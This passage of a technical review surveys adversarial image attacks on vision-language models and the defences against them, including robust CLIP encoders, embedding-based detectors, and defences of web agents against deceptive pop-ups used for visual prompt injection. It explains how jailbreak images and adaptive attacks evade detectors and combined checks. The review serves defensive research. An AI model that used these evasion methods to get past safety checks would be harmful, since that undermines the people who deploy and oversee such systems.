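| Attack | With the smooth imitation | With Chameleon's normal rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Image, first version | 70.0% | 0% |
| Image, second version | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Text (GCG) | – | 63.8% |

The left-hand column describes a modified model that nobody would deploy. On the unmodified model, the better image attack succeeded less often than the text attack. Image attacks needed less than half as much computation. That is some evidence that images are the easier route, but it is much weaker than the headline figure of over 70% suggests. A text attack designed in 2023, after the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, had closed much of the gap between text and image attacks.

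The jailbreak images did not transfer here either. Those built on the smaller Chameleon model never worked on the larger one, and they raised the success rate on a version of LLaVA only from 8.8% to 10%. Text produced by GCG succeeded 41% of the time on the same LLaVA model. The larger Chameleon model is a poor test of transfer because it refused almost everything, and even GCG's text succeeded on it at most 6% of the time.

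Removing the separate encoder therefore doesn't remove the weakness to altered images. It may still make attacks harder to prepare, because the attacker can no longer download an exact copy of the part that processes images, but how much this helps is uncertain. Rando and colleagues count GPT-4o among the models that process images and text together from the start, though OpenAI has published few details of its design. If they are right, the 41% to 45% success rates against GPT-4o in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* show that an attack built on models with separate encoders can transfer to a model without one. Models trained on similar images and text may learn similar features even if they share no parts.

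## Does hardening a shared encoder protect the models built on it?

Attackers can use one public encoder to prepare attacks on many models, and defenders would like to protect those models by hardening the encoder. If someone made a robust version of CLIP with nearly the same outputs, developers who keep CLIP's weights fixed could swap it in without retraining anything. This works fairly well against small changes to pixels, but the protection is partial, and the robust encoders that take the least compute to train recognise less detail.

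### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Mao and colleagues proposed the first method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2022. It uses CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs by matching each one to a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a dog". PGD alters each training image to make CLIP choose the wrong phrase, and training then adjusts the image encoder so that the altered image matches the right one. If $s_k$ is the similarity between the altered image and the phrase for class $k$, and $y$ is the true class, the loss is

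$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in this loss. It uses only ImageNet's classes, so training can badly distort the embeddings of anything else. It also depends only on an embedding's direction. Doubling an embedding's length leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, but a connector trained on the original lengths may no longer work properly.

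Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no labels or text. Let $f_0$ be the original image encoder and $f$ the new one. FARE trains $f$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

PGD searches for the change $\delta$ that moves the image's embedding furthest from $f_0(x)$, the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image, and training then adjusts the new encoder to bring the embedding back towards $f_0(x)$. Since $\delta = 0$ is allowed, a low loss also keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to their old values. If the target $f_0(x)$ were not fixed, an encoder could reach zero loss by giving every image the same embedding.

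Schlarmann and colleagues proved that staying close to the old embedding also preserves CLIP's comparisons with text. For any text embedding $t$,

$$|\cos(f(x),t) - \cos(f_0(x),t)| \le \frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2.$$

Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is less than 0.25 away. No similarity score can then change by as much as 0.05, so if two captions' scores were 0.10 apart, the caption that scored higher still does.

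In these experiments, both methods made two passes through ImageNet, which takes about 0.2% of the computation originally used to train CLIP.

### What carries over to a vision-language model

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA and changed nothing else. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those that people wrote for the same picture. The robust encoders in this table were trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and the attacks used the same limit.

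| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE therefore loses much less ordinary performance than TeCoA for about the same robustness. But even FARE's caption score falls by 60% at the budget it trained on. One likely reason is that FARE's training only limits how far an attack can move the embedding, and an attacker with the language model's gradients can push it in whichever direction harms the answer most.

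Hardened encoders do much better against attacks built on a different model. Images that Schlarmann and colleagues altered to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP also cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two models use different language models and connectors. When LLaVA instead used a version of FARE trained at 2/255, it scored 115.9 on the same images. Anyone who swaps encoders can therefore expect attacks prepared on the original CLIP to stop working, at least until attackers start building them on the new encoder.

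Forcing a model to write an exact sentence is also harder than spoiling its answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences, such as a false warning about vaccines, on 25 images each. With the original CLIP, LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence every time, even at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, it never did so in 150 attempts at that budget. Its captions could still be wrong. Under one such attack, LLaVA with TeCoA described a yellow train as a yellow bus at a petrol station, which counted as a successful defence because the caption wasn't the attacker's sentence.

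Image jailbreaks gave a similar result at much larger budgets. The attackers optimised a separate image for each version of LLaVA, then paired it with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests each version complied with.

| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

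The robust encoders removed nearly all of the image's effect at perturbations up to 32/255, though they had been trained at only 4/255. LLaVA still accepted the dozen or so requests that it accepts without an attack, because that behaviour comes from the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. The warning is sensible because the test used one existing attack that nobody had adapted to the new encoders.

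### What fine-tuning loses

CLIP is useful partly because it can recognise things it was never specifically trained to classify, and fine-tuning damages this ability. Across 13 image datasets other than ImageNet, Schlarmann and colleagues found that average accuracy without an attack fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with FARE and to 54.2% with TeCoA. Accuracy fell most on satellite photographs, from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE.

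The loss of normal accuracy is as bad in a smaller version of CLIP. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists results on nine datasets at a perturbation budget of only 1/255. On average, TeCoA raises robust accuracy from 2% to 21% but lowers normal accuracy from 60% to 34%. FARE raises robust accuracy to 18% and lowers normal accuracy to 47%.

Vision-language models built on these encoders also more often describe objects that aren't in the picture. On a standard test of whether a model can tell if a particular object is present, LLaVA scored 84.5 out of 100 with the original CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

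Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, blame the training data and the loss for much of this damage. TeCoA pulls every photograph of a dog towards the same phrase, so its loss does nothing to preserve the differences between dogs. Their method, AdvFLYP, follows CLIP's original training instead. It takes a million images from the web with their own captions, alters each batch of images together so that they no longer match those captions, and trains the encoder to match them again. An added penalty limits how far the embeddings of altered images drift. They report better results than earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 datasets, and steady improvement as they add more web data.

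Using a single phrase for each class also makes the attacks used in training too narrow. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to "a photo of a" followed by the animal's name. The attack always lowered that similarity, but it lowered the same images' similarity to fuller descriptions, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill, in only 64.8% of cases. They therefore trained the encoder on attacks against the average of several descriptions, after filtering out those that a language model had got wrong. This raised average robust accuracy on 15 datasets by at least 3.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

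Both 2026 methods still need little compute compared with training CLIP, and both address a fault in TeCoA. But their main tests measure classification, which is a poor predictor of how much detail a vision-language model would get from the encoder.

### Adversarial training from the start

The larger improvement has come from encoders trained adversarially on web-scale data from the start. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained one called ΔCLIP with CLIP's own loss, on images altered to mismatch their captions. Training began with small images and short attacks, then moved to larger images and longer attacks. It covered about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

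In LLaVA, ΔCLIP almost matched the original CLIP on ordinary pictures, with a caption score of 120.1 compared with 121.7. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 100.1 and FARE scored 52.8. When the encoders classified photographs of cars by model, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was 88.0% and FARE's was 12.7%. On satellite photographs, ΔCLIP's was only 5.0%. ΔCLIP is also a bigger network than the one FARE starts from and takes larger pictures, so adversarial training at scale may not explain all of its advantage over FARE.

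Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They tested a range of encoders in LLaVA and retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP to take pictures of the same size as the original CLIP does. Sim-CLIP, like FARE, keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's. The AdvXL encoders come from the work on adversarial training at scale described earlier, and AdvXLCLIP-L has the same design and size as the original CLIP encoder. All the attacks below use a budget of 8/255. Caption scores are averages over two datasets, and question accuracies are averages over four.

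| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, no attack | Captions, quick attack | Captions, strong attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
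| AdvXL-G | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web captions only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The quick attack tries to steer the model away from one correct caption. The strong attack uses several correct captions, then applies more computation to the images that withstood it. It removes two-thirds of FARE's apparent score, so a developer who ran only the quick attack would badly overestimate the protection. AdvXLCLIP-L does far better but still loses more than half its caption score.

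Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images paired with captions is the critical factor, and that size alone isn't enough. The ViT-B/16 result is weak evidence for this, because that network is much smaller than the others and was trained on far less data. A better comparison is between two versions of AdvXL-H, one of which had extra adversarial training on ImageNet labels. The extra training lowered the caption score on one dataset from 122.7 to 106.3 without an attack, and from 57.2 to 43.9 under the strong attack. It also lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 42.3% to 21.0%. This fits Xing and colleagues' explanation for TeCoA's losses.

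### Training the whole model

Defenders can train the whole model against attacks that go through all of it, but this fails if the encoder is weak. When Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the average caption score without an attack fell from about 100 to 55, and a strong attack still reduced it almost to zero. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure and describe their model as "completely crashed".

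Training the connector and language model around a robust encoder helps a little. Malik and colleagues did this with AdvXLCLIP-L, and under the strong attack, accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. Both scores fell slightly on inputs that weren't attacked. When they let the encoder change during this stage, the gain disappeared and the attacked caption score fell to 35.1. Wang and colleagues also let their encoder change, but very slowly, and accuracy on one set of questions under attack at 8/255 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%. Most of the protection in both studies still comes from the encoder, which has to be robust before the rest of the training can work.

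### Larger budgets and other attacks

The budget at which these defences fail differs widely between studies. Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 attack steps to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence. With FARE, the attack succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at 8/255 and 65% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps with fewer target sentences and found that attacks on FARE were already largely successful at 8/255. They had also retrained FARE for larger images, which may account for part of the difference. Attacks at 16/255 succeeded in 3.3% of attempts against the best model from Wang and colleagues, which had whole-model training at 8/255.

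All these budgets limit how much any one pixel can change. As with adversarially trained classifiers, the protection probably weakens against other kinds of change, such as a sticker or large changes to a few pixels.

Hardening an encoder doesn't address text planted in an image, though fine-tuned encoders may resist it by accident because they are worse at recognising text. In tests by Malik and colleagues, accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 42.9% with the original CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. This is a bad way to gain security, because it also makes the model less useful for signs, forms and screenshots. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 39.0%, so it kept most of the ability and presumably most of the exposure to planted instructions.

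Wang and colleagues noticed a connection between the two kinds of attack. When they attacked their robust models with a budget of 16/255 to make them write a chosen sentence, parts of that sentence began to appear as written words in the altered picture. A person is more likely to spot this than ordinary noise, but any other model that can read might also respond to it. Wang and colleagues suggest training on pictures with misleading text, but leave this to future work.

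### A shared defence and a shared target

Sharing clearly lowers the cost of defence per model. If hardening an encoder costs $C$, and fitting it to each of $n$ models costs $c$, the cost per model is

$$\frac{C}{n} + c.$$

FARE makes both terms small. $C$ is about 0.2% of CLIP's training, and $c$ is close to zero for models that keep the original encoder fixed, apart from testing them. For ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP, $C$ is far larger, but one organisation can do the training and release the weights. $c$ then consists of training a connector and adjusting a language model to suit the new encoder, which a developer of a new model would have to do anyway. Whole-model adversarial training can't be shared, and for one version of LLaVA it took Wang and colleagues about a day and a half on 32 graphics processors.

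Malik and colleagues argue that FARE's compatibility with CLIP also limits its robustness, because FARE has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings, which were never robust. This is plausible, but their experiments don't separate the effect of compatibility from that of training. FARE trained briefly on about a million images, while its large-scale rivals trained on web-scale data. The difference in robustness could come from the amount of training, especially since AdvFLYP improved with more data. A fair test would apply FARE's loss at the same scale. If FARE then matched its rivals, developers could have the stronger protection without retraining their models.

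Adding random noise to each image before the original CLIP processes it needs even less compute. Malik and colleagues found that this brought LLaVA's performance under attack close to that of robust models, even when the attacker averaged over the noise. They say the result doesn't extend to attackers who know everything about the defence and adapt to it fully. Randomised defences of classifiers have fared poorly, so noise is only a temporary substitute for a robust encoder.

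A widely used robust encoder would also be a common target, as the original CLIP is. The transfer test by Schlarmann and colleagues doesn't show how well attacks would spread between models that share a robust encoder, because they built all the attack images on models with the original CLIP. To measure that, researchers would need to build attacks on one model with FARE and try them on another. Attacks that change what a picture seems to show are the most likely to transfer, and jailbreaks the least likely, for the reasons given in the previous section.

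This is only a weak reason to avoid sharing a robust encoder, because the alternative for most of these models is the original CLIP, which attackers already have and can defeat with changes of one brightness level. Replacing CLIP with a robust encoder forces attackers to make larger changes or accept less control over the model's answer. The case for sharing is weaker for a developer who would otherwise train a separate encoder, as the developers of several recent open models did, because attackers would have no exact copy to practise on until the weights were released.

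Sharing also helps when someone finds a new weakness. FARE's loss works with any starting encoder, so the maintainers of a shared encoder could fine-tune it against the new attack while keeping its embeddings close to their old values. Each developer could then install the update without retraining their model, though the model would stay exposed until they installed it.

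## Can comparing images with text expose an attack?

A defender who can't replace an encoder can still compare images with text. CLIP places both in one space, so a system can measure how well an image matches the text a model has produced for it and treat a poor match as a sign of attack. The system can also try to correct a suspicious embedding before its other parts use it. Neither method requires retraining the encoder, so both take far less computing power to set up than adversarial training.

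The simplest check flags an image if its embedding is too far from its caption's. This fails against an attacker who has moved the image's embedding to match a false caption. In the ImageBind experiments described earlier, tiny changes made pictures match the attacker's label better than ordinary pictures match their own labels, so a check that used the same encoder would let them through.

### Redrawing the image from its caption

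Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, compare two images instead of an image and a text. Their method has four steps:

1. The vision-language model describes the incoming image.
2. An image generator draws a new picture from that description.
3. One or more image encoders compute embeddings for both pictures.
4. The system flags the input if the average similarity of the two embeddings is below a threshold.

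Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the model describes a car. The generator then draws a car, and an encoder compares the two pictures. The mismatch exposes the attack unless the attack has also fooled the encoder, in which case the encoder will place the altered dog close to the car. Fares and colleagues recognise this risk and use up to ten encoders, chosen at random for each image and with slight random changes to their weights.

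The table gives the share of images that each method sorted correctly into attacked and clean. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Attack | Direct image-text comparison with CLIP | MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Built using queries to the model | 58% | 99% |
| UniDiffuser | Transferred from another encoder | 59% | 95% |
| LLaVA | White-box | 52% | 85% |
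| OpenFlamingo | White-box | 51% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Transferred from another encoder | 51% | 67% |

MirrorCheck is much better than the direct comparison, but none of these attackers knew about it. "White-box" here means only that the attacker had the weights of the model that describes the image. On MiniGPT-4, four other detectors did better than MirrorCheck, at 80% to 85%.

Fares and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on UniDiffuser. The attacker knew the generators and all ten encoders, averaged over the random choices, and used a small network to approximate the gradient through the caption. MirrorCheck was still more than 98% accurate when it used seven or more encoders.

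That result is weak evidence, partly because the test used only ten pairs of images and targets. Even if a detector catches ten attacks out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The result is also suspiciously good, because accuracy against the ordinary transfer attack on UniDiffuser was only about 91% with seven encoders. An attacker who knows about the check can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack can't be easier to detect than the ordinary one. The adaptive attack tested was probably too weak, since its gradients had to pass through an approximated caption and then an image generator.

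The full check takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics processor. Using fewer drawing steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse.

### Cleaning the embedding

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) try to undo an attack instead of detecting it. They assume that an attack moves an image's embedding to a position that is unlikely for ordinary images, so they move it back towards more likely ones. One version, CLIPure-Diff, estimates likelihood using a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses the embedding's similarity to the text "a photo of a." with no class name, and runs hundreds of times faster than earlier cleaning methods because it needs no generative model.

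They derive a lower bound on the risk that cleaning fails:

$$\text{risk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla \log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2^2\,\sigma^2\Delta t\big] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ben}}).$$

The first term is small if likelihood changes smoothly from place to place. In it, $\sigma$ and $\Delta t$ describe the noise and the time step in their model of an attack. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how much attacked inputs differ from ordinary ones, so the bound is lowest when the two are easy to tell apart. On 512 ImageNet pictures, Zhang and colleagues found that attacked and ordinary inputs differed far more in CLIP's embedding space than in their pixels.

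However, they measured this with attacks on plain CLIP. An attacker who knows about the cleaning can look for a false embedding that seems ordinary, which shrinks the second term. The Odds are Odd detector failed in much the same way. A low lower bound also doesn't guarantee low risk, because the true risk can be well above it.

CLIPure's reported results are far better than those of adversarial training. It reached 91.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255. Its average robust accuracy across 13 other datasets at 4/255 was about twice FARE's. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly above the 90.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people, so it warrants a closer look.

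The mathematics of CLIPure-Cos gives another reason. Let $z$ be the attacked embedding and $t$ the embedding of the unfinished text. Following the gradient of their similarity only moves $z$ within the plane that contains $z$ and $t$, so the cleaned embedding must have the form $az + bt$. Apart from a scaling factor common to all classes, the score for class $c$, whose text embedding is $t_c$, becomes

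$$a\,(z\cdot t_c) + b\,(t\cdot t_c).$$

The first term is the rescaled attacked score. The second favours some classes over others, but the picture affects it only through $b$, which depends on how close $z$ was to $t$. The cleaning therefore adds no separate evidence about what the picture showed before the attack, so there is little reason to expect it to restore the right class under an attack designed around it.

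Zhang and colleagues call AutoAttack an adaptive attack, but it is not tailored to CLIPure. CLIPure also solves an optimisation problem for each input, and RobustBench excludes defences that do this.

### Correcting CLIP at test time

In 2022, Francesco Croce and others gave reason to be wary of defences that do extra work on each input. They re-tested a range of these defences for image classifiers and found that none clearly improved on the fixed model underneath, and some made it weaker. Several of the defences altered the incoming image to undo a possible attack, an idea that later defences of CLIP also use.

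Xing, Zhao and Sebe proposed one of these, test-time counterattacks (TTC), in 2025. They noticed that faint random noise often moves an attacked image's embedding less than an ordinary image's, an effect they call false stability. TTC uses this effect to decide which images to alter, then adds a perturbation to push each one's embedding away from where the attacker put it.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, point out that a correction strong enough for a large perturbation is too strong for a small one. Their method adjusts the correction to each image. It adds weak noise and then stronger noise, and measures how far the embedding moves each time ($d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$). From these it computes

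$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r.$$

If the embedding moves by 0.1 and then by 0.3, $r$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is about 0.11. The method makes ten copies of the image with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages their embeddings. It then moves the original embedding through that average to a point twice as far away. To avoid damaging ordinary images, it does this only if a score reaches 0.7. The score is $r$ plus a measure of how much CLIP's answer changes when the image is slightly blurred, shifted or recoloured. Text plays little part beyond supplying the class names.

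The next table gives average accuracy on 12 datasets under a ten-step PGD attack. AOM is an earlier method that averages noisy copies in the same way but applies a fixed correction to every image.

| Method | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE (fine-tuned) | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
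| AOM | 50.6% | 55.9% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 13.3% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

ReACT-CLIP did about as well under AutoAttack on nine of the datasets, keeping 58% to 61% accuracy at every budget.

These figures show two of the old warning signs of a weak attack. AOM is more accurate at 1/255 than with no attack, and ReACT-CLIP is more accurate at 16/255 than at 1/255. An attacker allowed to change each pixel value by up to 16 levels can also change it by only one, so ReACT-CLIP's true robust accuracy at 16/255 can't be above the 58.5% measured at 1/255.

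This happens because the attacker didn't know about the defence. Malik and colleagues state that they built every attack on plain CLIP, and that the tests of TTC, AOM and several similar methods also used attacks on plain CLIP. A larger attack on plain CLIP leaves a clearer trace, which makes it easier to correct. An attacker who knew about ReACT-CLIP could try to leave no such trace, or to keep the score below 0.7 so the correction never runs.

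The comparison with FARE is also probably unfair. FARE's near-zero accuracy suggests that the attacks on it used its own weights, because attacks built on the original CLIP did little damage to LLaVA once it had a FARE encoder. The same problem affects the survey by Fu and Zhang. In its results at 1/255, TTC averages 39% robust accuracy over nine datasets, and COLA, which realigns image embeddings with the text of the class names, averages 46%. Both are far above the figures for the fine-tuned encoders TeCoA and FARE. Fu and Zhang conclude that defences that need no training are more promising, but the figures don't support that ranking if the attacks on TTC were designed without taking the defence into account.

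Malik and colleagues also found that some earlier results were too high for a different reason. The usual attack pushes an image away from its true label, even when CLIP already misclassifies the image. A correction that reverses the push can then carry the image past its starting point and into the right class, so the defence gets credit for an image that CLIP got wrong before the attack. With strong settings, measured accuracy under attack rose to 85.3%, although plain CLIP scores only 66.5% without an attack. The same correction fixed almost none of the misclassified images that hadn't been attacked, because it was relying on information about the true label that the attack had added. The figures in the table exclude this effect.

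It is sometimes realistic to assume that an attacker doesn't know the defence. Someone who prepares one image on public CLIP and posts it where many systems will process it may not know which of them use a correction. ReACT-CLIP could help against such an attacker, and it needs only 14 encoder runs per image and no training. But it would offer much less protection against someone who targets one system and finds out how it works.

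### When two checks fail together

Adding a second check helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose each misses a share $p$ of attacks, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. Both miss the same attack with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each check misses 10% of attacks, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both checks |
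|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

Two checks that share an encoder are likely to be near the bottom of this table, because one false embedding can make both fail. Using several encoders helps less if they are all versions of CLIP, as they were in MirrorCheck's adaptive test. In the X-Transfer experiments, a single attack pattern also worked on CLIP encoders it wasn't built on.

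An attacker who knows about both checks can do better than any row of the table. The 10% miss rate comes from attacks that weren't trying to evade the checks, so it doesn't limit attacks that are. Such an attacker minimises a combined loss,

$$L_{\text{task}}(x+\delta) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{check 1}}(x+\delta) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{check 2}}(x+\delta),$$

where each $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to evading that check. If a suitable change exists for most images, most attacks will get through, even if the two checks seemed independent in earlier tests. With a shared encoder, the three goals hardly conflict, because moving the embedding serves all of them. With very different encoders, the attacker has to spread a limited budget over several goals, which gives the defender a better chance.

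### Web agents and pop-ups

The same questions arise for web agents, which may receive both a screenshot of a page and its code (HTML). Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences against pop-ups that look like ordinary website notices. Each pop-up's button leads to a harmful download or to a page that asks for a password or a permission, and this destination appears in the HTML but not in the screenshot.

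They tested two agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One sees only screenshots, and the other also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. A language model used feedback from the defence to rewrite the pop-up and change the page's appearance for up to ten rounds. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence stopped it. The table gives the average attack success rate for each class of defence.

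| Class of defence | Screenshot agent, fixed attack | Screenshot agent, adaptive attack | Agent with page elements, fixed attack | Agent with page elements, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| Detectors that inspect the page | 78.4% | 92.7% | 76.6% | 92.3% |
| A guard that checks each action | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Warnings or examples in the agent's prompt | 82.3% | 91.7% | 91.5% | 96.0% |

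Most of the defences did almost nothing even against the fixed pop-ups, so the high adaptive rates are less informative than they seem. The effect of adaptation is clearer for the exceptions. SnapGuard, a detector that reads only screenshots, limited the fixed attack to a success rate of 24.3% on the screenshot agent and 15.9% on the other, but the adaptive attack succeeded 78.3% and 80.6% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity, so a change of background could defeat it. On the screenshot agent, worked examples in the prompt limited the fixed attack to 36.9%, but the adaptive attack reached 69.8%.

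The guard, DeAction, compares each proposed action with the user's task. It did best on the agent with page elements, particularly when the pop-up asked for a permission, but it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Zhang and colleagues replaced its original model with the same small model that ran the agents, so DeAction might do better with the original model.

WARD, a detector designed to read the HTML as well as the screenshot, lowered the fixed attack's success rate by at most 2.3 points. Comparing the screenshot with a description of it wouldn't help, because the model already reads the pop-up correctly. The pop-up is deceptive because its button doesn't lead to what it appears to offer.

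Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attack fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the screenshot agent and 76.7% on the other agent. The detector seems to have learned largely to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers tested the retrained version only against the fixed attack, so the 0% is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

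### When a second input adds protection

A second input helps only if the attacker can't make it agree with the first. MirrorCheck's new picture doesn't meet this condition by itself, because the generator draws it from a caption that the attacker has already corrupted. The method's protection comes from an encoder that the attack hasn't fooled. The words on a pop-up and the HTML behind it both come from the attacker, so agreement between them proves little. The browser's record of which site a page belongs to is better evidence, because an attacker can use any address they control but can't normally make their page load from a bank's address.

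The second input also has to contain the information that reveals the harm. If a screenshot doesn't include the button's destination, no detector can use it to establish that a sign-in request leads to the wrong site. Given the destination, ordinary software could apply a fixed rule, such as never entering a password on a site the user hasn't approved. Like CaMeL and ROPE, such a rule doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text.

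When a system has to judge similarity, the check should use an encoder trained separately on different data, and preferably one with a different design. One perturbation is then less likely to fool both models, though it still can, because attacks sometimes transfer between separately trained encoders. The defender then needs to measure how often the whole system misses attacks optimised against every part of it, and how often it flags ordinary inputs. Multiplying the miss rates of the separate checks gives the system's overall miss rate only if their errors are independent, and an adaptive attacker will look for inputs that fool all the checks at once.
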